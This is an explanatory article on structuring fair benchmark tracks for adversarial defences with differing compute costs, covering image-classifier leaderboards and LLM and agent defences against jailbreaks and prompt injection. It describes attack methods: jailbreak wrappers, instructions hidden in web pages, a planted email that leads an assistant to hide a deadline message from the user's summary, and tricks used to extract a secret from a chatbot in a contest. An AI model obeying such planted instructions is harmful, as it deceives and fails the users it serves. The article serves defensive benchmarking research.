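# How to structure fair benchmark tracks for adversarial defences with differing computational costs

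## Adversarial defences, what they cost to run, and what a benchmark track is

An adversarial input is one that somebody has written or altered to make a machine-learning model go wrong. An adversarial defence is anything developers add to a model, or change in it, to make such inputs fail, such as extra training, a warning in the prompt, a filter, a second model that checks the first, or a redesign of the whole system. Researchers compare defences on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and attacks with a published scoring method. Some defences add nothing to the cost of running the model and others multiply it, but a ranking by robustness score alone does not reflect this difference. How to compare such different defences fairly is an open question in benchmark design.

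### Three kinds of adversarial input

In the classic case, an attacker who knows the inner workings of an image classifier can compute a tiny change to each pixel of a photograph that makes the classifier mislabel it, although the picture looks the same to a person. Testers limit the size of the change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for image classifiers, sets the limit for small colour images at 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

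In a jailbreak, an attacker rewrites a harmful request until a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, answers it despite being trained to refuse. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, put it into a cipher, or present it as a programming exercise. Some attackers use a second LLM to try one wording after another. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, counts an attack as successful if the answer fulfils the original harmful request. It does not judge the answer against the rewritten prompt, because that wording may no longer resemble what the attacker wanted.

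In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves an instruction in something an agent will read, such as a line in a web page's code that a browser does not display, rather than addressing the model directly. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to do things like open web pages, read mail and run commands. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller sources, and confirmed 15,387 such instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% of them were in parts of the page that human visitors never see. Most were crude. In tests on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Google reported on its security blog that it also found mostly pranks and experiments, but it counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

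Attackers can plant instructions in emails as well as web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. A fake marketing email in the inbox tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In a successful attack, the assistant does both, and the user receives a summary that looks normal.

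### Where a defence spends its computation

Xu and colleagues sort 20 jailbreak defences by when they use computation. Seven use it in training, ten in a single round while the model handles a query, and three in several rounds per query. Defences for agents can also use computation at each step the agent takes, and one request may take dozens of steps.

Adversarial training takes place before a model is deployed. At each training step, developers attack the current version of the classifier and then train it to label the attacked images correctly. This takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that generating a single adversarial example in testing takes dozens of forward passes (runs of the model) and backward passes (calculations of how a change in the input would change the output). Training normally uses shorter searches for adversarial examples,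 but repeats them across the whole data set many times. The finished classifier takes no more computation to run than an undefended one of the same design. Such a defence is called static because its computation is finished, or at least fixed, before the test input arrives. Fine-tuning can do something similar for language models. CircuitBreaker, which retrains a model to interrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers, added no tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process and produce) and 0.21 seconds of delay when Xu and colleagues measured it.

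A guard model runs once per query. Llama Guard, for example, is a separate LLM that classifies a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), another survey, which covers only guards, distinguishes guards that act before, during and after the main model's run. A guard that blocks a prompt before the main model runs also saves the computation needed to answer it. The guard's task also affects the overhead. In measurements by Xu and colleagues, Llama Guard added about 636 tokens and 0.82 seconds, while Aligner, a second model that rewrites the answer, added about 2,279 tokens and 29.68 seconds, although the table in their survey lists both as single-pass defences.

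*SmoothLLM* (2023) makes N copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the main model on every copy and combines the responses into one. With N set at 10, the model runs ten times per answer. The method relies on the fragility of attack strings found by computer search, which tend to stop working when a few characters change, whereas an ordinary question survives some misspelling. Some defences for image classifiers instead run an optimisation loop on every input, adjusting the picture or the classifier over many rounds before they return a label. These are usually called adaptive test-time defences.

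Per-step defences make at least one model call for each of an agent's actions or tool results. *MELON* (2025) runs each step a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools. It reports an attack if a tool call from the real run closely resembles one that the masked run has produced, because the call then probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user. The cost of a per-step defence depends on how often it calls a model. On a set of software-repair tasks, *AgentBouncer* (2026) found that one Llama Guard query per task added almost nothing to the agent's cost, while AgentSentinel, which averaged 63.7 calls per task, added 364%. Defences that redesign the whole system can be slower still. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays one to two orders of magnitude above those of the undefended agent for CaMeL and IPI-Guard, two designs that isolate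 the agent's decisions from untrusted text.

### The measures

The usual score for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack, and an attacker finds perturbations that make it mislabel 260 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 66%. The definition covers every perturbation within the limit, and nobody can check them all, so Croce and colleagues treat the measured figure as an upper bound, which a better attack may lower but cannot raise.

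For language models and agents, the usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach their goal. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, an overall ASR of 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The ASR depends on the attack as much as on the target. Xu and colleagues recorded an ASR of 1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, against an attack that mutates ready-made templates, and 79.5% against one that disguises the request as another task.

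This is why testers want adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. A filter might let through only 2% of stock attacks (an ASR of 2%), but 40% once the attacker knows what the filter detects. These figures are invented, but Dziemian and colleagues point to defences with a reported ASR of 0% that later adaptive attacks easily bypassed. Testers also set an attack budget, which is the number of queries or tokens, or the amount of computation or money, that an attacker may use on one target, for instance 50 attempts.

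The remaining measures need something to compare with. The base system is the same model or agent with the defence removed. Take an invented email assistant that, without a defence, completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks, gives way to 100 of 200 attacks and uses 10,000 tokens per task. Clean utility is how well the system does its ordinary work when nobody attacks, here 80%. If a defence makes the assistant so suspicious that it completes only 76 tasks, clean utility has dropped by four points. The overhead ratio is the cost of the defended system divided by the cost of the base system on the same tasks:

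overhead ratio = cost with the defence / cost of the base system

If the defended assistant uses 11,000 tokens per task, the ratio is 1.1. The ratio has to be given with its unit, since a defence can add few tokens but still be slow. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the ratio in tokens. The AgentSentinel figure above, an added cost of 364%, is a ratio of 4.64 in money.

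A low ratio can be a bad sign. In a comparison of agent defences, *ActGuard* (2026) lists a normalised token cost of 15.50 million for the undefended agent and 0.78 million with Tool Filter, which restricts the tools available to the agent. The ratio is about 0.05, and ASR fell from 51% to 6%, but the agent's utility score also fell, from 35.36 to 5.36. Tool Filter reduced token use and ASR largely by stopping the agent from doing its job, so a cost figure means little without a utility figure.

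### What a track does

A track is a part of a benchmark with its own admission rules and ranking. The rules hold certain conditions constant so that readers can attribute differences in score to the method. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture, has tracks that differ in the images and in the perturbation the attacker may use. Its robust models reach 27% to 64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The lower scores on CIFAR-100 are not evidence that its developers did worse work, because its images are harder to classify.

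Conditions can also differ within a track. Extra training data gives an entrant a clear advantage, and Croce and colleagues mark the entries that used it. Extra computation at the time of use raises the same problem. If one defence runs the model ten times per answer and another runs it once, the first may have the lower ASR because its idea is better or because it uses nine more runs.

Without a defence, the email assistant has an ASR of 50%. Defence A cuts this to 20% at 1.1 times the cost of the base system, and defence B cuts it to 15% at 4 times the cost. Suppose both have the same clean utility. A ranking by ASR puts B first. A ranking by points of ASR removed per unit of added cost puts A far ahead, because A removes 30 points for an extra 0.1 and B removes 35 points for an extra 3. Both calculations are correct. A bank whose assistant can move money might pay the difference to stop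 another 5 attacks in every 100, but the operator of a free service probably would not.

A defence C with an ASR of 25% at twice the base cost is easier to judge, because it is worse than A on both measures. A and B are on the Pareto frontier, the set of entries that no other entry beats on one measure without losing on another, and C is not. The frontier does not rank A against B, so the benchmark's organisers have to choose a rule for that, preferably before anybody enters.

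Benchmark organisers can handle the difference in computation between defence A and the more demanding defence B in four ways. They can admit only one kind of defence, such as those that finish their computation before the test input arrives, so that A and B compete only if both are of that kind. They can limit every entrant to the same amount of computation, say twice what the base system uses, in which case B must use less or stay out. They can run separate tracks for different amounts of computation, so that A and B each compete with defences that use a similar amount. Or they can report computation beside the robustness score without ranking defences by it, and let readers choose between A and B.

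## The case for admitting only one kind of defence

If defences differ too much for one test to compare them, organisers can admit only those that the test can handle. RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers, has worked this way since 2020. Its organisers wanted scores that readers could trust, because many published defences had turned out to be far weaker than their developers claimed. They therefore excluded the designs that most often produced inflated scores. These include defences that run an optimisation loop on every input, which also require some of the most computation, although the organisers were not trying to limit computation.

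### The three exclusions

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker changes the pixels to raise the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A defence can stop this search by making the classifier label altered pictures correctly, or merely by making the gradient useless. In the second case, pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker with another method can find them. Croce and colleagues wrote three rules to keep such defences off the leaderboard.

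The organisers exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero with respect to the input. Some defences, for example, round every pixel value to one of a few levels, so a slight change to a pixel usually has no effect and the attacker can't use the gradient to find a direction. Evaluators then have to use gradient-free attacks, which are generally weaker, or replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation designed for that defence. The organisers considered such approximations hard to standardise, and they knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone.

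The organisers also exclude randomised classifiers, which might add noise to a picture before labelling it. Because the randomness changes the result, a gradient from one run is an unreliable guide to the next. Attackers can average gradients over many runs, but this does not always work. Robust accuracy also becomes harder to define. If a classifier labels the same attacked picture correctly seven times out of ten, it is unclear whether the picture should count towards the score. The organisers accept that randomness can improve robustness, and some mathematical proofs of robustness depend on it.

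The remaining exclusion covers classifiers that run an optimisation loop at inference, the adaptive test-time defences of the previous section. A gradient-based attack has to backpropagate through every iteration of the loop, which the organisers describe as very difficult or extremely compute-intensive, so evaluators usually design a separate attack for each defence.

Earlier benchmarks without such rules had run into problems. The site RobustML collected developers' claims and relied on outsiders to test them, but too few did. Another comparison accepted any defence, and in a few cases its robustness estimates were higher than the developers' own. RobustBench's organisers decided that reliable scores mattered more than accepting every defence.

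### One attack for every entrant

The rules let RobustBench test every entrant with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step sizes, but differ in how they measure the classifier's error. The third looks for the smallest change that gives a picture a chosen wrong label. The last, Square Attack, ignores gradients and makes random changes, keeping those that bring the picture closer to being misclassified. The attacks run in sequence, each trying only the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Nobody tunes AutoAttack to a particular defence, and the organisers run it themselves instead of relying on developers' figures.

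Running AutoAttack is practical only because the permitted classifiers are fast. On a single GPU, Croce and colleagues measured evaluation times from 1.6 hours for a small classifier with low robustness to 15.1 hours for a larger, more robust one. A robust CIFAR-10 classifier took 11.8 hours. If a defence made that classifier 46 times slower, and the evaluation slowed in proportion, AutoAttack would take more than three weeks. At 518 times slower, it would take more than eight months. Both multiples come from real defences, described below. Even with that much time, AutoAttack would be a poor test of them, because it was not designed for classifiers that change during inference.

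A fixed attack also gives the attacker about the same amount of computation against each entrant. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list inconsistent computational budgets among the problems in comparing attacks.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a permitted classifier too. Square Attack runs after the gradient attacks, which use more information, so it should find few adversarial examples that they missed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2%, AutoAttack prints a warning and the leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable. The organisers added this flag after testing a classifier whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the figure to 18.50%, mostly through its gradient attacks, but Square Attack accounted for a suspiciously large part of the drop. When the organisers ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, robust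 accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard ranks entries by "best known robust accuracy", the lowest figure anyone has obtained, and this has changed the order at the top. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operator to a classifier after adversarial training, scored 44.78% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, about two points above the classifier it started from. An attack that used an approximate gradient for part of the defence lowered the score to 42.25%, slightly below that classifier, and RobustBench ranks it second. On CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack figures, so it ranks a MeanSparse model first, at 75.28%. RobustBench's best known figure for the same model is 73.10%, which again puts it second. Adaptive attacks are therefore still needed, although the exclusions make a fixed attack much more trustworthy.

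### Nine test-time defences re-evaluated

The best evidence for the rule against optimisation loops comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, in which Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for each of nine recent defences of this kind. Seven alter the picture before the classifier labels it, to try to remove the attacker's changes, and the other two adapt the classifier's internal calculations. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence, including the loop and any auxiliary networks, but cannot predict its random numbers. They also tested the base system, the static classifier underneath each defence, and measured how much longer the defended version took to label a picture.

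The table identifies each defence by the first author of the paper that proposed it. The images come from CIFAR-10. The limit on the attacker's changes is the usual 8/255, except for Chen, where it is 2/255.

| Defence | Inference time, relative to the static classifier | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured robust accuracy | Static classifier alone | Gain or loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
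| Kang | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 |
| Qian | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 |
| Alfarra | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0 |
| Hwang | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |
| Wu | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 |
| Chen | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 |
| Yoon | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 |
| Mao | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 |
| Shi | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |

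All nine defences were less robust than reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. The defences from Kang, Hwang, Wu and Mao made the classifier easier to attack, and Alfarra's made no difference. Those from Qian, Chen and Shi added a few points of robust accuracy to classifiers that had almost none without them.

Yoon's defence is harder to dismiss because its gain of 33.7 points over an undefended classifier is large. But it takes 176 times as long to run, and static defences do better. RobustBench's package page, which Croce and colleagues maintain, lists a small classifier with 43.21% robust accuracy that was trained with a fast form of adversarial training and has no loop.

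Several of the inflated figures came from using AutoAttack to generate images for attacking a different classifier, which it was not designed to do. Kang's developers attacked the static classifier and then tested the resulting images on the defended one. But when AutoAttack fails to fool a classifier, it returns the original image by default. The static classifier was already fairly robust, so most of the supposedly adversarial images were unchanged. In the evaluators' tests, the defended classifier scored 60.9% with this method and 52.2% when they used the most promising failed attempts instead of the originals. Mao's developers had the same problem.

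Alfarra's defence adjusts the picture to increase the classifier's confidence in the label it has already chosen. This almost never changes the label, so it can rarely correct a mistake, but it does hide the information that many attacks use to find one. When the evaluators tried an attack that uses only the final label, the result was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

Shi's defence makes 110 forward and backward passes to clean up a picture before classifying it. The developers had tested it with a simple one-step attack on the static classifier. When the evaluators attacked it using gradients averaged over several stages of the clean-up, robust accuracy fell from 51.02% to 3.7%. The most effective attack differed between defences, which supports the organisers' view that no standard test covers them all.

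Some of the figures need qualification. Chen's developers had claimed about 50%, but the evaluators got the 34.5% in the table when they repeated the original test on a classifier they had trained themselves. They rebuilt Wu's defence from its description because its developers had not released the code. They ran Mao's on batches of 50 pictures instead of 512 to fit it on one processor, which may have weakened it. The time multiples depend on the hardware and on how well the code is written. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Hwang's defence did help, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, although the evaluators could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

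The study is strong evidence that a leaderboard should not rank these defences on their developers' figures or on a standard attack, but weaker evidence for excluding them permanently. Nine methods are too few to settle whether computation at test time can ever improve robustness, and the evaluators still called the approach promising. They also wrote that RobustBench's restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models", even though Croce is the first author of both papers. The evaluators were able to test all nine defences, but each one took expert work, and it would be hard to find enough experts for a leaderboard with a hundred entries.

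The organisers of RobustBench acknowledge that the rules could discourage research in the excluded directions, and promise to lift them once reliable standard evaluations exist. They list a standard evaluation for defences that adapt at test time as a possible next step. They already accept classifiers with verified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the label. The package page also exempts defences with provable guarantees from its general criticism of designs that break the three rules. The reason for the exclusions does not apply to these defences, because a proof does not depend on how good the attack was.

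### The costs that the rules leave out

The rules are an imprecise way to limit computation, because they depend on whether AutoAttack can test a defence rather than on how much computation it needs. A classifier that adds random noise once takes practically no extra computation, but the rules exclude it. MixedNUTS is on the leaderboard even though it has to run two large networks and combine them. A version of Kang's defence is also listed, at 64.20%, although the 2022 study treats it as a test-time defence. Developers who submit a classifier fill in a field for the number of forward passes it makes, but the public leaderboard has no column for it.

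The organisers' rules are the wrong way to make a benchmark compare defences that need similar amounts of computation, since a limit on forward passes would do that directly. One can reply that the organisers never promised to equalise computation, and that their rules still remove the most extreme differences. Five of the nine defences in the table take more than 45 times as long as the classifier underneath.

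The rules also ignore the computation that developers spend before the classifier is in use. The best entries depend heavily on it. These are the top six on CIFAR-100, as RobustBench listed them in April 2026:

| Rank | Method | Robust accuracy | Network | What the developers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better Diffusion Models | 42.66% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic training images |
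| 2 | MeanSparse | 42.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | An extra operator in the top-ranked classifier |
| 3 | MixedNUTS | 41.80% | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | A second network; 50 million synthetic images for the robust one |
| 4 | Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss | 39.18% | WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million synthetic training images |
| 5 | Better Diffusion Models | 38.77% | WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million synthetic training images |
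| 6 | Adaptive Smoothing | 38.72% | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | A second network and a mixing network; 50 million synthetic images for the robust one |

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, a thousandth of the number that these developers generated. RobustBench has a column for extra data but evidently does not count synthetic images, because it marks both Better Diffusion Models entries as having used no extra data. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard does the same. A 2024 version, which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used in a test prompt for language models, lists 50 million synthetic images for each of the top two entries but no extra data. There is a case for the distinction, since a generator trained only on the benchmark's own pictures brings in no outside photographs. But generating 50 million pictures and training on them takes a great deal of computation, which may be more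 than a small university group has available.

Model size also affects robust accuracy. Improving Robustness using Generated Data (2021) appears on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with three sizes of network. Its robust accuracy is 58.50% with the small PreActResNet-18, 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with WideResNet-70-16. The 7.6-point difference between the smallest and the largest is as big as the gap between first and twelfth place on the whole list. A reader comparing one group's small classifier with another group's large one could easily mistake the effect of size for the effect of a better method.

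*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also suggests that model size matters. In its tests, a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by about 13.4% on average, compared with about 3.2% for a tenfold increase in training data. These averages cover a wider range of classifiers than RobustBench ranks, so they only roughly indicate how much size affects results on the leaderboard.

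A larger network also needs more computation to run, which the overhead ratio does not measure. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its number of layers, and the second is a width multiplier. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the width. By that estimate, WideResNet-94-16, the network in first place on CIFAR-10, needs about nine times as much computation per image as WideResNet-28-10. Both have an overhead ratio of 1, as adversarially trained classifiers do, so an operator could not use the ratio to compare their running costs.

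*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) observes that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with extensive computing resources. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier leading methods had used more computation than their level of robustness required. A ranking by robust accuracy alone gives developers no reason to avoid this waste. The group's own classifier now holds first place, so the efficiency findings also helped to raise its score.

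The organisers partly answer this. The leaderboard shows each entry's architecture, lets readers search by it, and mentions synthetic images in a note under the title. In their paper, they name compact networks and fast training as goals that readers should consider when comparing methods. Training also happens only once, and somebody who downloads a finished classifier doesn't have to do it at all. A rule about inference alone is reasonable for that person, but it leaves out too much for somebody who wants to know which training method is best. The notes don't help enough, because they give the number of images but not the hours of computation.

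Even for static defences, it can be hard to tell how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* looked for an undefended counterpart to each of 186 robust classifiers on RobustBench. It found published results for exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases and had to use a related network for 94 others. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the robust classifiers were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images than these counterparts. RobustBench lists each entry's clean accuracy but not that of an undefended counterpart, so readers cannot see this loss.

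### Language models and agents

RobustBench's rules would fit language models badly. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so many would break the rule on randomness even without a defence. SmoothLLM is random by design, and per-step defences such as MELON work only while the agent is running. Only a minority of the jailbreak defences in the survey by Xu and colleagues are applied entirely during training. A benchmark limited to those would be easy to run but of little use to an operator deciding whether to add a filter or a guard model.

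Organisers could keep the principle but replace the particular rules, admitting any defence that a standard attack can test reliably. Croce and colleagues expected the structure of their benchmark to carry over to other fields, including natural language processing, and invited specialists to try. But a reliable standard attack is hard to find. AutoAttack became the standard for classifiers because it lowered the reported robustness of almost every permitted classifier that researchers tried it on. For language models, results still depend heavily on the choice of attack, as the widely differing success rates against Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. Until an attack is as dependable for agents as AutoAttack has been for static classifiers, organisers who use a standard attack to decide which defences to admit risk admitting those that happen to resist that attack.

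### The leaderboard in 2026

The three exclusions were still in force in May 2026, more than five years after the organisers first said they might loosen them. The WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues then ranked first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44% for early adversarial training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also listed it first in June. The classifier that led with 66.56% when the organisers published their description of the leaderboard had dropped to eleventh among downloadable models.

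Progress on the leaderboard has slowed or stopped. The 98 classifiers that *VanillaBench* counted on the main CIFAR-10 track in July 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the project's code as March 2025. Researchers may have run out of improvements, moved on to language models, or stopped submitting their work. The scores are therefore a good record of what static defences achieved up to 2024, but a better classifier could now exist that isn't on the list.

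## The case for one budget cap for every entrant

RobustBench admits only classifiers that its standard attack can test. Contest organisers usually set limits instead and rank the entries that run within them. On this view, defences are comparable once they all face the same limits, and an elaborate method that can't beat a simple one under those limits doesn't deserve to rank higher.

### Two kinds of cap

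A resource cap limits what a defence uses while it runs, such as seconds per input, memory or model calls, while an architecture cap limits its components, for instance to a prompt and one filter, or to helper models below a certain size. Developers under a resource cap can build anything that stays within the limit, but an architecture cap stops them from adding a large second model, however fast it answers. An architecture cap usually limits computation too, since a system allowed one extra model call can't make ten.

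### The 2024 SaTML contest

The fullest example for language models is a capture-the-flag contest that ran alongside SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. The organisers put a secret of six letters and digits into a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Defenders tried to stop attackers from extracting it. The 163 registered teams each got a $20 credit for querying the models, and could defend GPT-3.5, Llama-2 70B or both.

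A defence had up to three parts. In the mandatory prompt, the defender could add up to 512 characters of instructions after the sentence containing the secret. The defender could also add a Python filter, a single function of at most 512 characters that checked or altered each answer and had to finish within a set number of processor cycles. The third part, also optional, was a language-model filter, an instruction of at most 512 characters for a second model call that edited the answer before the user saw it. Defenders chose which filter ran first. Each message therefore took at most two model calls, one to answer and one to filter.

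The organisers had to read the submissions themselves to check that teams were not getting around these limits. A team could have cheated by letting the filter answer the user's question, so that the user never saw output from the model that held the secret. The rules prohibited this, along with obfuscated code.

The organisers also tested whether each chatbot was still useful, because one that refuses every request never leaks anything. They used exam-style questions from the MMLU and ARB collections and added conversations of their own. They set lenient pass marks and expected any defence that left normal conversations alone to pass easily, but they accepted only 44 of the 72 defences.

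Attackers could practise on each defence before a scored phase, in which they lost points for every chat. All 44 defences leaked their secret at least once. Of the 137,063 chats, 5,461 (about 4%) ended with a correct guess. The organisers could still rank the defences because they counted how many teams had broken each one.

The three winning teams made little use of the model filter, the only part of a defence that required another run of a language model. All three put decoy secrets in the prompt and relied on Python to remove the real one. Team Hestia's Python filter also put the whole answer in capitals, so that an attacker who recovered the characters would not know which were lower case. The team used its model filter only to restore normal capitalisation, because the filter often made unwanted changes when given harder tasks. Team RSLLM used its model filter on GPT-3.5 to repair capitals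 that its Python code had scrambled. It also told the filter to refuse answers that might reveal the secret in an unusual format, but did not rely on this to stop adaptive attacks. Team WreckTheLine had no model filter. Attackers got around the changes to capitals by asking the chatbot to list the characters one by one and label each as a digit, a lower-case letter or a capital.

The length limit mattered more to these teams than the limit on model calls. RSLLM had collected a long list of countermeasures and used ChatGPT to compress it into a prompt that fitted. A second model call may still be worthwhile, since these were 2023 models and a longer instruction might have made the filter more useful.

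The caps also didn't make the underlying models equal. According to Hestia, six of the seven best defences ran on Llama-2. The team attributed this to GPT-3.5 following instructions better, including an attacker's instructions to encode the secret in a complicated way. A defender who picked Llama-2 therefore gained an advantage that had little to do with the prompt or the filters.

### The limits in other contests

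For the NIPS 2017 conference (now NeurIPS), Google Brain ran a contest in which 107 defended image classifiers faced 156 attack programs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that each program had 500 seconds per batch of 100 images. The organisers interrupted slower programs and gave a defence no points for images it had not labelled.

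The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) added a challenge for defenders in 2020. Entrants submitted programs that detect Windows malware, and attackers then altered malicious files to get past them. Ceschin and Botacin (2021), who won the 2021 defender challenge, list its requirements in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*.

In the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, five university teams defended coding assistants against automated attackers from five other teams. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a combination of both kinds of cap. The tightest time limit comes from Digital Farabi's *AI Security Test CTF Challenge*, held in Almaty in April 2026, where entrants wrote filters to protect a password.

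| Contest | Limit on resources | Limit on parts | Protection of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017, image classifiers | 500 seconds per 100 images | Any program that labels images | No points for an image without a label |
| MLSEC 2020 and 2021, Windows malware | 5 seconds per file | Free choice of model, features and training data | False positives below 1%, false negatives below 10% |
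| SaTML 2024, chatbots | One filter call per message; a processor limit for Python | A prompt and two filters, 512 characters each | Pass mark on exam-style questions |
| Amazon Nova 2025, coding assistants | 45 seconds and 800 tokens per response | A core model with 8 billion parameters; helper models with at most 800 million in total | Score falls with lost utility |
| Digital Farabi 2026, chatbots | 100 milliseconds per prompt for filters | Two Python filters; 500 characters before and 500 after the system prompt | One point lost for each safe prompt blocked |

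Amazon gave every defender the same core model, which avoids the problem with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Sahai and colleagues capped the helper models to stop teams from having a 70-billion-parameter model correct the small core model's output. Defenders could pass a message through several versions of the core model in sequence within 45 seconds, but could not generate several responses in parallel. The judges might not have accepted SmoothLLM, but if they had, it would have had to process its altered copies of a prompt one after another.

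Organisers can also limit the information a defence can use. Entrants to an Android malware contest at SaTML 2025 could use only DREBIN, a set of features that describes an app by up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no properties. According to *DeepTrust* (2025), they could not run the app and record its behaviour, or look at its network traffic. This restriction rules out some computationally heavy methods without requiring organisers to measure computation.

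### Testing usefulness before admission

A useless defence can easily stay within a cap, so organisers need to check separately that each defence is useful. They have done this at different points.

In MLSEC and at SaTML 2024, a malware detector could not take part if it raised false alarms on 1% or more of harmless files, however well it resisted attack. This rule keeps the ranking simple because only robustness separates the entrants. But developers can let false alarms rise to just under the limit without losing rank. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.9% competes on equal terms with one at 0.1%, although the difference would matter a lot to an antivirus company.

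Amazon instead reduced a team's defence score when the team's assistant became less useful than the base model. Under such a rule, even small losses of usefulness count, but the result depends on how the organisers weigh usefulness against robustness.

These weights are easy to get wrong. Digital Farabi gave contestants two points for each of 18 attacks they blocked before it reached the model. They gained a point for each of five safe prompts they let through and lost a point for each one they blocked. Anyone with at least 30 points could go on to the live round. A filter that blocks every prompt would qualify with 31 points, because it gains 36 for the attacks and loses only 5 for the safe prompts. A separate pass mark for the safe prompts would have kept it out.

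### Enforcement and realism

A time limit is easy to enforce if the organisers run the code themselves, since they only need a timer. They don't have to understand how a defence works or decide which category it belongs to. This is an advantage over RobustBench's rules, which require somebody to judge whether a classifier has usable gradients.

Caps also keep the evaluation manageable. In the 2017 contest, the organisers ran every defence on the output of every attack, with 5,000 images divided into 50 batches, for a total of about 835,000 runs. At 500 seconds each, these would have occupied the contest's 100 virtual machines for 48 days. At the 51 seconds that the winner typically needed, they would have taken about five days. Without a limit, a few very slow entries could have made the contest impossible to finish. Kurakin and colleagues gave the cost of computation as the reason for the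 rule, and Sahai and colleagues wrote that their 45-second limit made tournaments with thousands of conversations practical.

Their other reason was that people have to use these systems. A coding assistant that takes minutes to reply has a problem that ASR doesn't measure, as does a malware scanner that holds up every file. Ceschin and Botacin's research team, SECRET (2020), ran into this problem when adapting one of its own detectors for MLSEC. The software that read the files took more than five seconds on some of them. The team replaced it with a program that needed about two seconds, but the new program read some properties of the files differently, so the team had to adjust the detector too. Without the limit, the team could have entered the slow version without anyone noticing.

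Such realism may reduce the number of entries. About 60 people registered for MLSEC in 2020, but only two teams submitted a valid defence, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). The organisers had expected more, and blamed the difficulty of building a complete working detector. The time limit was only part of that difficulty.

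### Where to draw the line

The main objection to a cap is that the organisers can decide the winner by choosing the number. In the earlier email assistant example, a cap at twice the base compute excludes defence B, so A wins, while a cap at 4 times admits B, which then wins. A reader who sees only the ranking will learn nothing about a defence that the cap excluded.

This is less of a problem if the cap comes from a real deployment. A bank that needs an answer within two seconds cannot use a defence that takes ten. But a general benchmark has no single deployment to copy, and the limits in the table range from a tenth of a second to 45 seconds. The strictest leaves time for pattern matching and perhaps a tiny classifier, but hardly for a call to a language model.

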